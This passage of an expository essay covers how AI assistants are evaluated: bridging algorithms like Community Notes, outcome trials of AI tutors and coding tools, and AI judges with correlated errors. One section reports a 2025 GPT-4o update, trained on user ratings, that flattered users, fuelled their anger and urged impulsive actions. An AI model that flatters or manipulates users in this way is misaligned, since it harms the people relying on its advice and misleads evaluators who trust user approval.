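rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept i_u is how lenient the rater is. The rater factor f_u and the item factor f_n are positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The item intercept i_n, used as the note's score, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint.

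The system estimates the factors from the ratings alone, giving similar factors to people who rate alike. The product f_u · f_n is therefore a simple form of the item-by-group interaction that needs no demographic labels.

Suppose the mean is 0.2, raters are neither lenient nor severe, and the two sides have factors of +0.8 and −0.8. Consider two items:

| | Intercept | Factor | Rating from first side | Rating from second side | Average |
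|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Item B | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.02 | −0.42 | 0.30 |

The first side's rating of A, for example, is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.73. (The equation can produce predictions below 0 or above 1.) A panel drawn only from the first side prefers B, while an evenly mixed panel prefers A.

With an even mix of raters, a plain average is enough to find the better item. But if more than about 77 percent of the raters come from the first side, the average favours B, although A still has the higher intercept. Bridging can work with sides of unequal size, as long as each has enough raters.

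### Why a one-sided panel cannot separate broad appeal from partisan appeal

Now suppose that every rater has the same factor, *c*. The part of the rating that depends on the item is then i_n + c · f_n. For any number *t*,

(i_n + c · t) + c · (f_n − t) = i_n + c · f_n

An item with intercept i_n and factor f_n therefore gets the same ratings as one with intercept i_n + c · t and factor f_n − t. If c is 0.8 and t is 0.9, item B's intercept of 0.10 and factor of 0.9 become an intercept of 0.82 and a factor of 0. The first pair of values describes an item that one side favours, and the second describes one that everybody likes. It is impossible to tell which is correct from these people's ratings, however many are collected.

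A computer would still produce an estimate, because the fitting procedure penalises large values, which selects one of the equivalent solutions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) fits a version of the model to Community Notes data, with a penalty on intercepts five times the penalty on factors. With every rater's factor held at 0.8 and plenty of ratings, this procedure would attribute about 24 percent of any item's appeal to its intercept. Item A would get an intercept of 0.13 and item B 0.20, so the result would only repeat the first side's preference.

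Adding raters from the second side solves the problem because the gap between the two sides' ratings is 1.6 · f_n. For item A the gap is 0.16, so its factor is 0.1, and its intercept can then be calculated. The gap is easier to detect when the raters are further apart. If their factors were +0.1 and −0.1, the evaluator would need 64 times as many ratings to estimate f_n as precisely. A company with a one-sided panel should therefore spend its money on recruiting raters from the other side, since reanalyzing the existing ratings can't replace them.

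### How bridging performs in use

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Twitter users and found that people with different political views considered the notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by the 84 percent rule. On the live site, people who saw the selected notes were less likely to reshare the posts they were attached to. The researchers worked for Twitter, but outsiders can check the algorithm because X publishes the code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the status of 99.7 percent of notes.

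*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the periods before and after bridging began in 2022. Contributors and notes became less divided by ideology, while raters' leniency and the notes' helpfulness stayed the same. Perhaps people learned that partisan notes didn't get published and wrote fewer of them. But contributors also joined and left over the same period, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of that turnover from the effect of learning.

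In simulations, the method's accuracy depends heavily on who rates. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm was highly accurate when 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes. But in a larger, less complete data set, almost 80 percent of the published notes were unhelpful when the notes were highly polarised and the raters were not. This fits the algebra above, since the algorithm had few raters from opposite sides to compare.

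### What bridging can miss

Bridging can detect only the divisions that appear in the data, and Community Notes can represent only one of them at a time. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Two people on the left may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, the note has bridged that disagreement, but a model with only a political axis counts their ratings as two approvals from the same side.

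Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5 percent of those that caused the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. The second axis is unlikely to be noise, because it improved predictions of ratings left out of the model's training data.

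A shortage of raters can also lower the share of notes that get published. X published 7.76 percent of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings each note received, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 percent. The Greek rate was low because too few people were rating the notes, not because the publication rule was biased against them. An evaluator who applied bridging to a small panel would have the same problem in any language.

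Another objection is that bridging favours bland items. "Ask your doctor" offends nobody, but detailed advice about fasting with diabetes may please some users and annoy others. The stable helpfulness of notes after 2022 only partly answers this objection, because the note intercept measures broad appeal and could stay high even if notes became less informative.

Blandness is also a bigger problem for chatbots than for Community Notes. Everyone who sees a post sees the same note, so requiring broad appeal is reasonable, but a chatbot can give different people different answers. A developer could use bridging to flag answers that one side rejects, then choose the most helpful of the rest.

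The most serious objection is that an average over viewpoints can hide a minority's justified complaint. For example, users abroad might reject an answer because they know its crisis number won't work for them. The penalty on large factors tends to put the zero point of the scale near the majority. Suppose 90 percent of raters have a factor of +0.2 and the rest have −1.8. If all of the majority approve the answer and all of the minority reject it, the equation fits perfectly with an item factor of 0.5 and a value of 0.9 at the zero point. Subtracting the equation's mean term of 0.2 gives the item an intercept of 0.7, well above item A's 0.45.

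As a safeguard, X requires a note's factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which would narrowly exclude this item. But if one in ten of the minority approved, the factor would be 0.45 and the item would pass. It is safer for an evaluator to examine the lowest rating the model predicts for any group of raters, and to investigate factual objections however few people make them. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite research arguing that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to adopt the majority's view, and that systems should weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement.

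### Asking raters to predict other people's answers

A minority is sometimes right because it knows something the majority doesn't. Consensus models tend to rate such people as less competent, and bridging treats their objection as a difference in viewpoint. McCoy and Prelec's rule, which selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, sometimes picks the minority's correct answer. It can be used on a single question, while consensus models need answers to many.

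The method relies on people's own answers influencing their predictions of how others will answer. McCoy and Prelec cite an experiment in which about half of the students asked were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". The willing students predicted that 61 percent of others would agree to do it, and the unwilling students predicted 30 percent. This influence can be reasonable, because a person's own answer is some evidence of what other people think.

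Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are sound and half contain a subtle error. If 80 percent of raters approve a sound answer and 70 percent approve a faulty one, a majority vote would pass them all. Suppose the raters know these figures but not which kind of answer they are looking at. By Bayes' theorem, a rater who approves an answer should think it has a 53 percent chance of being sound and predict 75.3 percent approval. A rater who rejects it should put that chance at 40 percent and predict 74 percent approval. The average prediction is about 75 percent in either case. If 80 percent actually approve, approval is more popular than predicted and the answer is probably sound. If only 70 percent approve, rejection is more popular than predicted and the answer is probably faulty, even though most raters approved it.

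In this example, the method has to detect a gap of only five percentage points, which would take roughly 350 raters to do reliably. It also needs raters who can predict fairly accurately how others judge, and real people know much less about this than the hypothetical raters here. McCoy and Prelec's full model allows for noisy predictions, and it performed well compared with other statistical models on data from seven studies, on topics including art prices and skin lesions.

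The method assumes that one answer is correct, so it can't identify the best condolence message. If a religious message is more popular than people predicted, they underestimated how much their neighbours like religious messages, but the secular message may still suit others better. Predictions can still help an evaluator choose a panel for such questions. British raters could predict how Kenyans will rate a sample of answers, and Kenyans could then rate the same answers. If the predictions are accurate, the British raters know something about the Kenyan standard, even if they don't share it. If the British raters are confident but wrong, the evaluator has found answers for which a British panel can't replace Kenyan users.

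## Checking ratings against what happens to users

To claim that an assistant is useful, an evaluator needs an outcome check, which compares the ratings with what happened to people who used the assistant. This is true even when the panel includes people from every group that uses the assistant, and the groups agree with one another as closely as their own members do. Such agreement rules out many local conventions as the explanation for the ratings, but it shows only that the groups all approve of the answers. People in every group can enjoy flattery or overlook the same wrong drug dose.

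### Similar ratings, different results

Imagine an assistant that helps people apply for a housing benefit. Two groups of users give it similar average ratings, 4.5 and 4.4 out of 5, but 80 percent of the first group complete their application, compared with 45 percent of the second. With 100 users in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in completion rates runs from about 22 to 48 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

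The second group's high rating makes sense if users give it at the end of the chat. Perhaps many people in that group have documents from abroad, which the application form rejects. They would have rated the advice when it seemed clear and friendly, then discovered the problem a week later.

The evaluator should next test whether ratings predict success equally well in both groups. Suppose 60, 30 and 10 percent of the first group give scores of 5, 4 and 3, and 55, 30 and 15 percent of the second group do. The table shows the share of people at each score who complete the application, with two possible patterns for the second group:

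| Score given | First group | Second group, pattern A | Second group, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 57% | 48% |
| 4 | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 50% | 17% | 40% |
| All users | 80% | 45% | 45% |

In pattern A, the success rate rises by 20 percentage points with each extra rating point, just as in the first group. The second group's ratings still help predict who succeeds, but a 5 from this group predicts a success rate little higher than a 3 from the first. In pattern B, the second group's ratings barely predict success, so the company should measure completed applications instead.

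Even the first group's ratings could stop predicting success if the company trained the assistant to raise them. Making the assistant more flattering might raise many ratings from 4 to 5 without getting any more applications accepted.

The completion rates don't measure benefit either, because benefit depends on what people would have achieved without the assistant. If 78 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would have completed the application without it, the assistant raises the completion rate by 2 percentage points for the first group and 25 for the second, so the group with the worse result gains more.

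### Designing an outcome check

The best way to find out how users would have done without the assistant is to give it to a random half of each group. Comparing heavy users with light users is much less reliable. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of an AI maths tutor in Arizona, in which pupils who solved at least two problems a week with the tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But the pupils who used it more may have been more motivated, and might have done better even without it.

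Users should help choose the outcomes, because they know what they wanted from the system. People with diabetes who fast for Ramadan might want to complete the fast safely, while a hospital might count only emergency admissions. The evaluation may also need a separate outcome for people who never use the system. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, Barshay (2026) reports on a randomized trial in which teachers saved time but students felt less motivated to learn. Asking only the teachers would have missed this effect on students.

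Measuring the effect on each group separately requires many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations in one group, an evaluator needs about 250 people with the assistant and 250 without it. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects on two groups requires about 2,000 people in all, and more if the evaluator assigns whole classrooms rather than individuals.

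No company can run such a trial for every answer, so it makes sense to collect ratings alongside the outcomes and learn when the ratings can be trusted. *StudentBench* (2026) collected both. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and measured how much they learned. Experts also compared study plans that different AI tutors had written from the same test results. Researchers can use these data to check whether the tutors whose plans experts prefer also teach the most.

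### Developers who felt faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that software developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. The 16 participants had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

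A more varied panel would not have caught the mistake. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions. The economists expected AI to save 39 percent of the time, and the machine-learning experts expected 38 percent. The developers judged their work reasonably well in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

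The confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 39 percent longer, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI could help them less. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. If so, they may have benefited in a way that the time measurements missed.

The result is also weak evidence about current tools. METR (2026) described a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study now appeared to be 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4 percent faster, although both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting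 tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Once people depend on a tool, those who value it most won't join a comparison group that has to go without it. Users' approval can therefore ruin an outcome check, as well as mislead an evaluator who skips one. The check is easier to run before launch, or if evaluators promise the comparison group access a few months later.

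Self-reported benefits from AI have grown. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between self-reports and measurements.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The company trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

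The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and said that launching it was "the wrong call". The company had no pre-launch test for flattery, and its trial with users recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which mostly measure whether people like a model. Recruiting more users from more countries might only have produced more approval.

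This is weaker evidence than the METR trial, because OpenAI published no measurement of how the update affected people's lives. The testers' warning was also vague, and some were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. Testers presumably often dislike changes that turn out to be harmless. Still, the company could have asked some of the trial users a week later whether they had acted on the model's advice and what happened. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the results from users look good.

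People can also fail to notice a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI answered 7.2 percentage points more test questions correctly than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent, but they did not rate their own knowledge any higher. Some of the gain may have come from cheating, since students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test. But if most of the gain was real, an evaluator who relied on self-assessment would have wrongly concluded that the tool didn't help.

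### AI tutors in different settings

The effects of AI tutors vary too. Google's trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), had teachers build maths lessons around the company's AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths and practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, tested a chatbot that the University of Maryland had connected to its course materials. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own classes. All four trials chose at random which classes, grades or instructors would get the AI:

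| Trial | Students | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 in 12 secondary schools | Maths test | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools | Maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Final grades, in sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and maths | Exams without AI | +0.32 |

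An effect of 0.26 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Place alone can't explain the spread in effects, because the two university trials had opposite results. The tools and how people used them also differed greatly. In Sierra Leone, teachers prepared the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed what they had learned. About 69 percent of pupils in the AI classes used the tutor for at least 12 hours during the trial.

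In Tennessee, 96 percent of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Pupils asked for its help in an even smaller share of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. They also couldn't isolate the tutor's effect, because many of the control classes used other maths software. The difference from Sierra Leone may be due to chance, since the confidence interval there ran from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee result.

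The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the chatbot, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If using it caused the entire fall in grades, users' grades would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1 percent, which is hard to believe. Access may have changed how other students or the instructors behaved, but chance differences among just 30 instructors could also have contributed. Across all courses, the estimated effect was −0.29 and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

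Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in the mode that guides students toward an answer instead of giving it. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effects of offering a chatbot than about the effects of AI tutoring. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost says the study produced no clear findings. The university has held off on a wider launch.

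Differences within a single trial are better evidence that benefit depends on the user, because everyone has the same tool and takes the same test. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of starting maths skill. If that relationship is linear, pupils one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and those one below gained about 0.06. Teachers said that pupils rushed to class and asked for more time with the tutor, but an evaluator would not have been able to tell from this how little the weaker pupils were learning from it.

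In the university trial with the positive result, students' measured approval depended heavily on how the question was worded. Exam scores rose, but satisfaction in the usual course evaluations did not detectably change. When Li and colleagues asked students directly about the AI, 16 times as many said it had improved their experience as said it had worsened it, although only 41 percent of students answered the survey.

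Researchers would need to use the same tool, teaching plan and test in several countries to measure the effect of place. Google is running trials of its tutor in different countries, which could provide some of this evidence if the lessons and tests are similar enough.

### Whose outcomes, and when?

Someone also has to choose which outcomes to measure, and that choice can change the conclusion. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got early access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework than those who had to wait. On a midterm exam without AI, their adjusted scores were 2.47 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI company and a critic of AI could each cite the outcome that seems to support their view.

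People can also choose among analyses of the same outcome. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in the Tennessee trial. He founded Khan Academy, though the organisation did not design or run the study. The 0.14 is the estimated effect of taking part for a full year, whereas the lower figures also count pupils who had left the remedial classes. Both kinds of estimate are legitimate, but a school district that wants to know how much the programme will raise scores overall needs the lower figures.

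Evaluators can limit this freedom by publishing their outcomes and analysis plan before the trial starts, and by having outsiders do the measuring. Google did both in Sierra Leone, where an independent organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used the tutor. Even with both precautions, the choice of outcome isn't neutral. All four tutor trials relied on test scores or grades, and a parent who cares more about curiosity could object to all of them. But people can argue about an outcome when they know what it is, and they can't tell from an average rating of 4.4 what each rater was looking for.

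Harms that develop slowly are a more serious problem. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An eight-week trial could also miss these changes. Benefits can fade too, as the test-score gains did in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. A later test without AI and a follow-up with people who stopped using the system would help with both problems.

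Most trials, however long, have too few users to detect rare harms. If none of 300 users is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 users with no cases. Nobody should wait to see whether children fall ill before rejecting an answer with the wrong dose, so for dangers like this a pharmacist's objection is enough to stop a launch.

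The last objection is that the user's approval is itself part of some benefits. If a Korean user feels insulted when a chatbot addresses them too informally, no exam result or completed form can show that the tone was respectful. For tone, the user's reaction is one of the outcomes, but it has to come from the person the chatbot addressed, not a rater who reads the conversation later. It also matters when the user is asked, because a widow may be too distressed to judge a condolence message on the day it arrives and may know better a month later whether it comforted her.

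## AI judges as a substitute for a varied panel

Recruiting people from every group of users is slow and expensive, and finding out what happens to those users takes even longer. Many evaluators therefore use AI models as judges, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call the dominant way to evaluate language models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 hospital patients and required four scores for each attempt, or 12,000 in all. Experts could not score so many, so three AI judges did, with their scores calibrated against 300 expert scores. The AI judges were consistently stricter than the experts. AI judges are very cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, paid about $157 for more than 50,000 judgements, or roughly a third of a cent each.

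A single AI judge has its own biases. Arena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70 percent more often than people do. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a preference for related models in all four model families it tested. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six data sets, their panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias toward related models and cost less than a seventh as much. If models from different companies make different mistakes, such a panel could cheaply offer some of the benefits of a varied human panel.

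### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli tested whether models do make different mistakes, using nine from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main task, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A model was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so by the formula for the effective number of raters, the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Three other tests gave similar results:

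| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single judge | Accuracy expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main collection | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

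On the main task, all nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent of such labels would have been wrong.

The obvious remedies did little to help. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from rival companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two models from OpenAI.

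More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped either. The best of the stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Dawid and Skene's algorithm lowered accuracy on the main task from 72.0 to 70.7 percent, which is unsurprising because it assumes that raters err independently.

A panel of AI judges can still be useful, because the best single judge is known only in hindsight and an evaluator without reference labels might pick the worst one. In *SynthAVE*, the panel of 21 AI judges outperformed each of its members, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

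### The human reference

The human majority defined the right answer on most of Kohli's tasks, so a model that shared the annotators' biases would look more accurate than one that didn't. Some of the models' shared errors may also be differences of convention. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the mistakes came from choosing "contradiction" too readily. "A dog is running on a beach" and "A dog is asleep indoors" contradict each other only if both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment, and people and models may differ in how readily they assume this.

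But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. The test with chatbot answers, which used fixed reference answers instead of a crowd's majority, gave the lowest figure.

Kohli's comparison with people is less certain because it treats annotators as interchangeable. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but ten labels from people with the same background could be worth much less.

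The comparison also favours people because the answer most of them chose is treated as correct. When there are two options, a majority of the annotators can therefore never be marked wrong on an item, whereas all nine models can. A fairer test would use a reference that neither people nor models had defined, and would record where each annotator came from.

Kohli also accepts that judges might be less correlated on open-ended tasks than when choosing labels. *RoPoLL* (2026) studied 13 judges rating the quality of answers and found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of 1.4 to 2.0 independent votes. But these correlations seem to be between the judges' scores rather than their errors, and good judges should give similar scores, so the true limit is probably higher.

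### Different companies, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies.

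Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models look alike, since they would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The 60 percent figure therefore shows that models share errors, but not that they share more of them than people taking the same exam.

When an AI judge uses its own answers as the answer key, it marks another model's answer correct whenever both make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. A company that uses an old model to judge a better new one could therefore miss some of the improvement.

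Han and Kim tested more recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Five judges from three companies compared pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which a user had already picked a winner. Their median agreement with the users was 0.22 (kappa). Each judge's choices also produced a ranking of nine AI systems, and the correlation of these rankings with the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau).

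Evaluators often repeat a test with a judge from another company to check the result. Users had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each identified it in 22. Both were wrong about the same pair, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake. GPT-6 Luna was right about only 7 of the 14 pairs on which it had a clear preference, possibly because it ran with its reasoning turned off. Requiring Luna to agree with one of the other two removed most of its mistakes but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Agreement between two judges therefore doesn't prove that they are right, although a second judge can expose a bad one.

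One user's vote is a noisy standard. Han and Kim cite an Arena study in which 12 AI judges matched the user only 60.6 percent of the time, even when all 12 chose the same answer. If 65 percent of users prefer the better answer, even a perfect judge will match a random user only 65 percent of the time, so a low match rate doesn't necessarily mean the judges are bad.

Averaged over many votes, the ratings from all five of Han and Kim's AI judges were lower than users' ratings for systems from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba. The lower ratings may be justified, since style can sway users. But if they reflect a bias, no panel drawn from these five judges could reveal it, because all five share it.

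*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tests AI judges against outcomes rather than opinions. The judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of something to see which does better. Sixteen votes from one judge were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Repeating the procedure reproduced all 31 confident verdicts, but on new tests consensus was not evidence of what users had done.

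### Choosing judges for their differences

Li, Yu and Li (2026) provide the best evidence that evaluators can reduce the overlap, in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. They gave 32 models the three language tasks that Kohli had used. By Kohli's measure, the 32 were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than the original nine.

But that measure records only whether a judge was wrong. If 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third, judges that pick the second or third label are both wrong, although they depart from the majority in different directions. The 32 judges were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 votes on a measure that takes the direction into account.

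Li and colleagues also calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate picture of human opinion. If a share h_l of people choose label *l*, the shares in a random sample of *m* people have an expected squared error of

(1 − Σ_l h_l²) / m

For the 60–30–10 split, the numerator is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If all 32 judges choose the first label, the squared error of their shares is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Setting 0.54 / *m* equal to 0.26 gives *m* ≈ 2.1, so the 32 judges are worth about two people on this item. Across the three tasks, the real panels were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people. A different set of 32 judges was worth only 1.5 people at rating whether online comments were toxic. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be worth at most about four people on the language tasks.

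Choosing the judges carefully did help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them, which increased the direction-sensitive measure by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. A mediocre judge that makes unusual mistakes can evidently add more than an excellent one that makes the same mistakes as the others, much as a human panel can gain from a somewhat less accurate rater from another group.

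The accuracy gains may be partly luck, because 0.1 points is one item in 1,000 and the search chose the best of thousands of panels using the same items they were tested on. The gain in diversity looks too large to dismiss as luck. But an evaluator needs to know how people judge the items to find such a panel, so the method still needs human raters.

### Can models stand in for cultural groups?

Even AI judges with completely independent errors wouldn't represent users in Kenya or Poland. To do that, a model would have to predict how those users judge an answer. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict if most raters in each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map would call an item unsafe. They fine-tuned two of the models on human ratings and only prompted the other two.

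The models did better than always answering "unsafe" on DICES and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three data sets with all four quadrants. They did worst on the quadrant that combines secular and survival values and the one that combines traditional and self-expression values. Existing safety data has too few raters from those same two quadrants, so the models did worst where an evaluator would most want a substitute. All four models were small, and stronger ones may do better.

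Simulated groups can also be too uniform. Pothugunta and Lalor had ten models answer the World Values Survey as if they were people from ten countries, using six prompts for each model. They then used cultural consensus theory to measure consensus by how much of the variation a single factor explained. Models showed more consensus than people on 10 of 12 topics in ethnically mixed countries and on 8 of 12 in more homogeneous ones.

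On corruption, the models gave the country's consensus answer to at least 80 percent of the questions but exaggerated how much people agreed. On science and technology, they gave the consensus answer to fewer than half of the questions and still agreed more than people did. The second pattern is more dangerous, since an evaluator would see a firm consensus that doesn't exist in the country. On some topics, such as happiness and well-being, people agreed more than the models did.

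Five of the ten models come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and each model answered six times. This probably accounts for some of the extra agreement, since models from the same family are likely to give similar answers, as is one model answering repeatedly.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared people with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the ten-question hate speech survey. A scale built from the models' answers alone ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.92). But all nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median human rater. If that were the only difference, an evaluator could correct for it by shifting the models' scores.

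The models also applied different standards, which a shift can't fix. They used the general label "hate speech" more freely than people did, but were usually less likely to say that a comment dehumanised its target or called for violence or genocide. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general strictness would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The question on violence, where high agreement concealed a faulty response scale, was one of three on which the order of the responses broke down for the models. An evaluator could not have detected any of these problems from the models' agreement with one another.

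Simulation is improving. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model choose which characteristics to consider for a given survey question besides age and gender, such as religion or education. They build groups from public population statistics, have a model write several viewpoints for each group, and average the answers it predicts from them. Across 131 countries, their predictions were 8 to 26 percent closer to real national opinion than an earlier method's, without any training on survey answers.

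The remaining errors are large. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match, the distance from real opinion was between 0.24 and 0.33. For comparison, predicting an even split when people divide 80–20 gives a distance of 0.23 or 0.27, depending on the base of the logarithm. The method also worked best when every group counted equally, whatever its share of the population. If the simulated groups closely resembled the real ones, weighting them by their actual shares should have worked better. Wu and colleagues could only estimate those shares roughly, which may be part of the explanation, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the method's predictions for any single group.

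A model trained on survey answers can still fail to reproduce how much people's answers vary. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a model fine-tuned on the World Values Survey gave every simulated respondent the same answer to one question, although real people's answers varied substantially. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did the same. Accuracy scores can hide this failure, because if 80 percent of people choose one answer, a model that always gives it will be right 80 percent of the time and never give the minority's answer. These studies also concern opinions in surveys, and predicting how someone will react to a chatbot's condolences may be harder.

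### Jobs that suit AI judges

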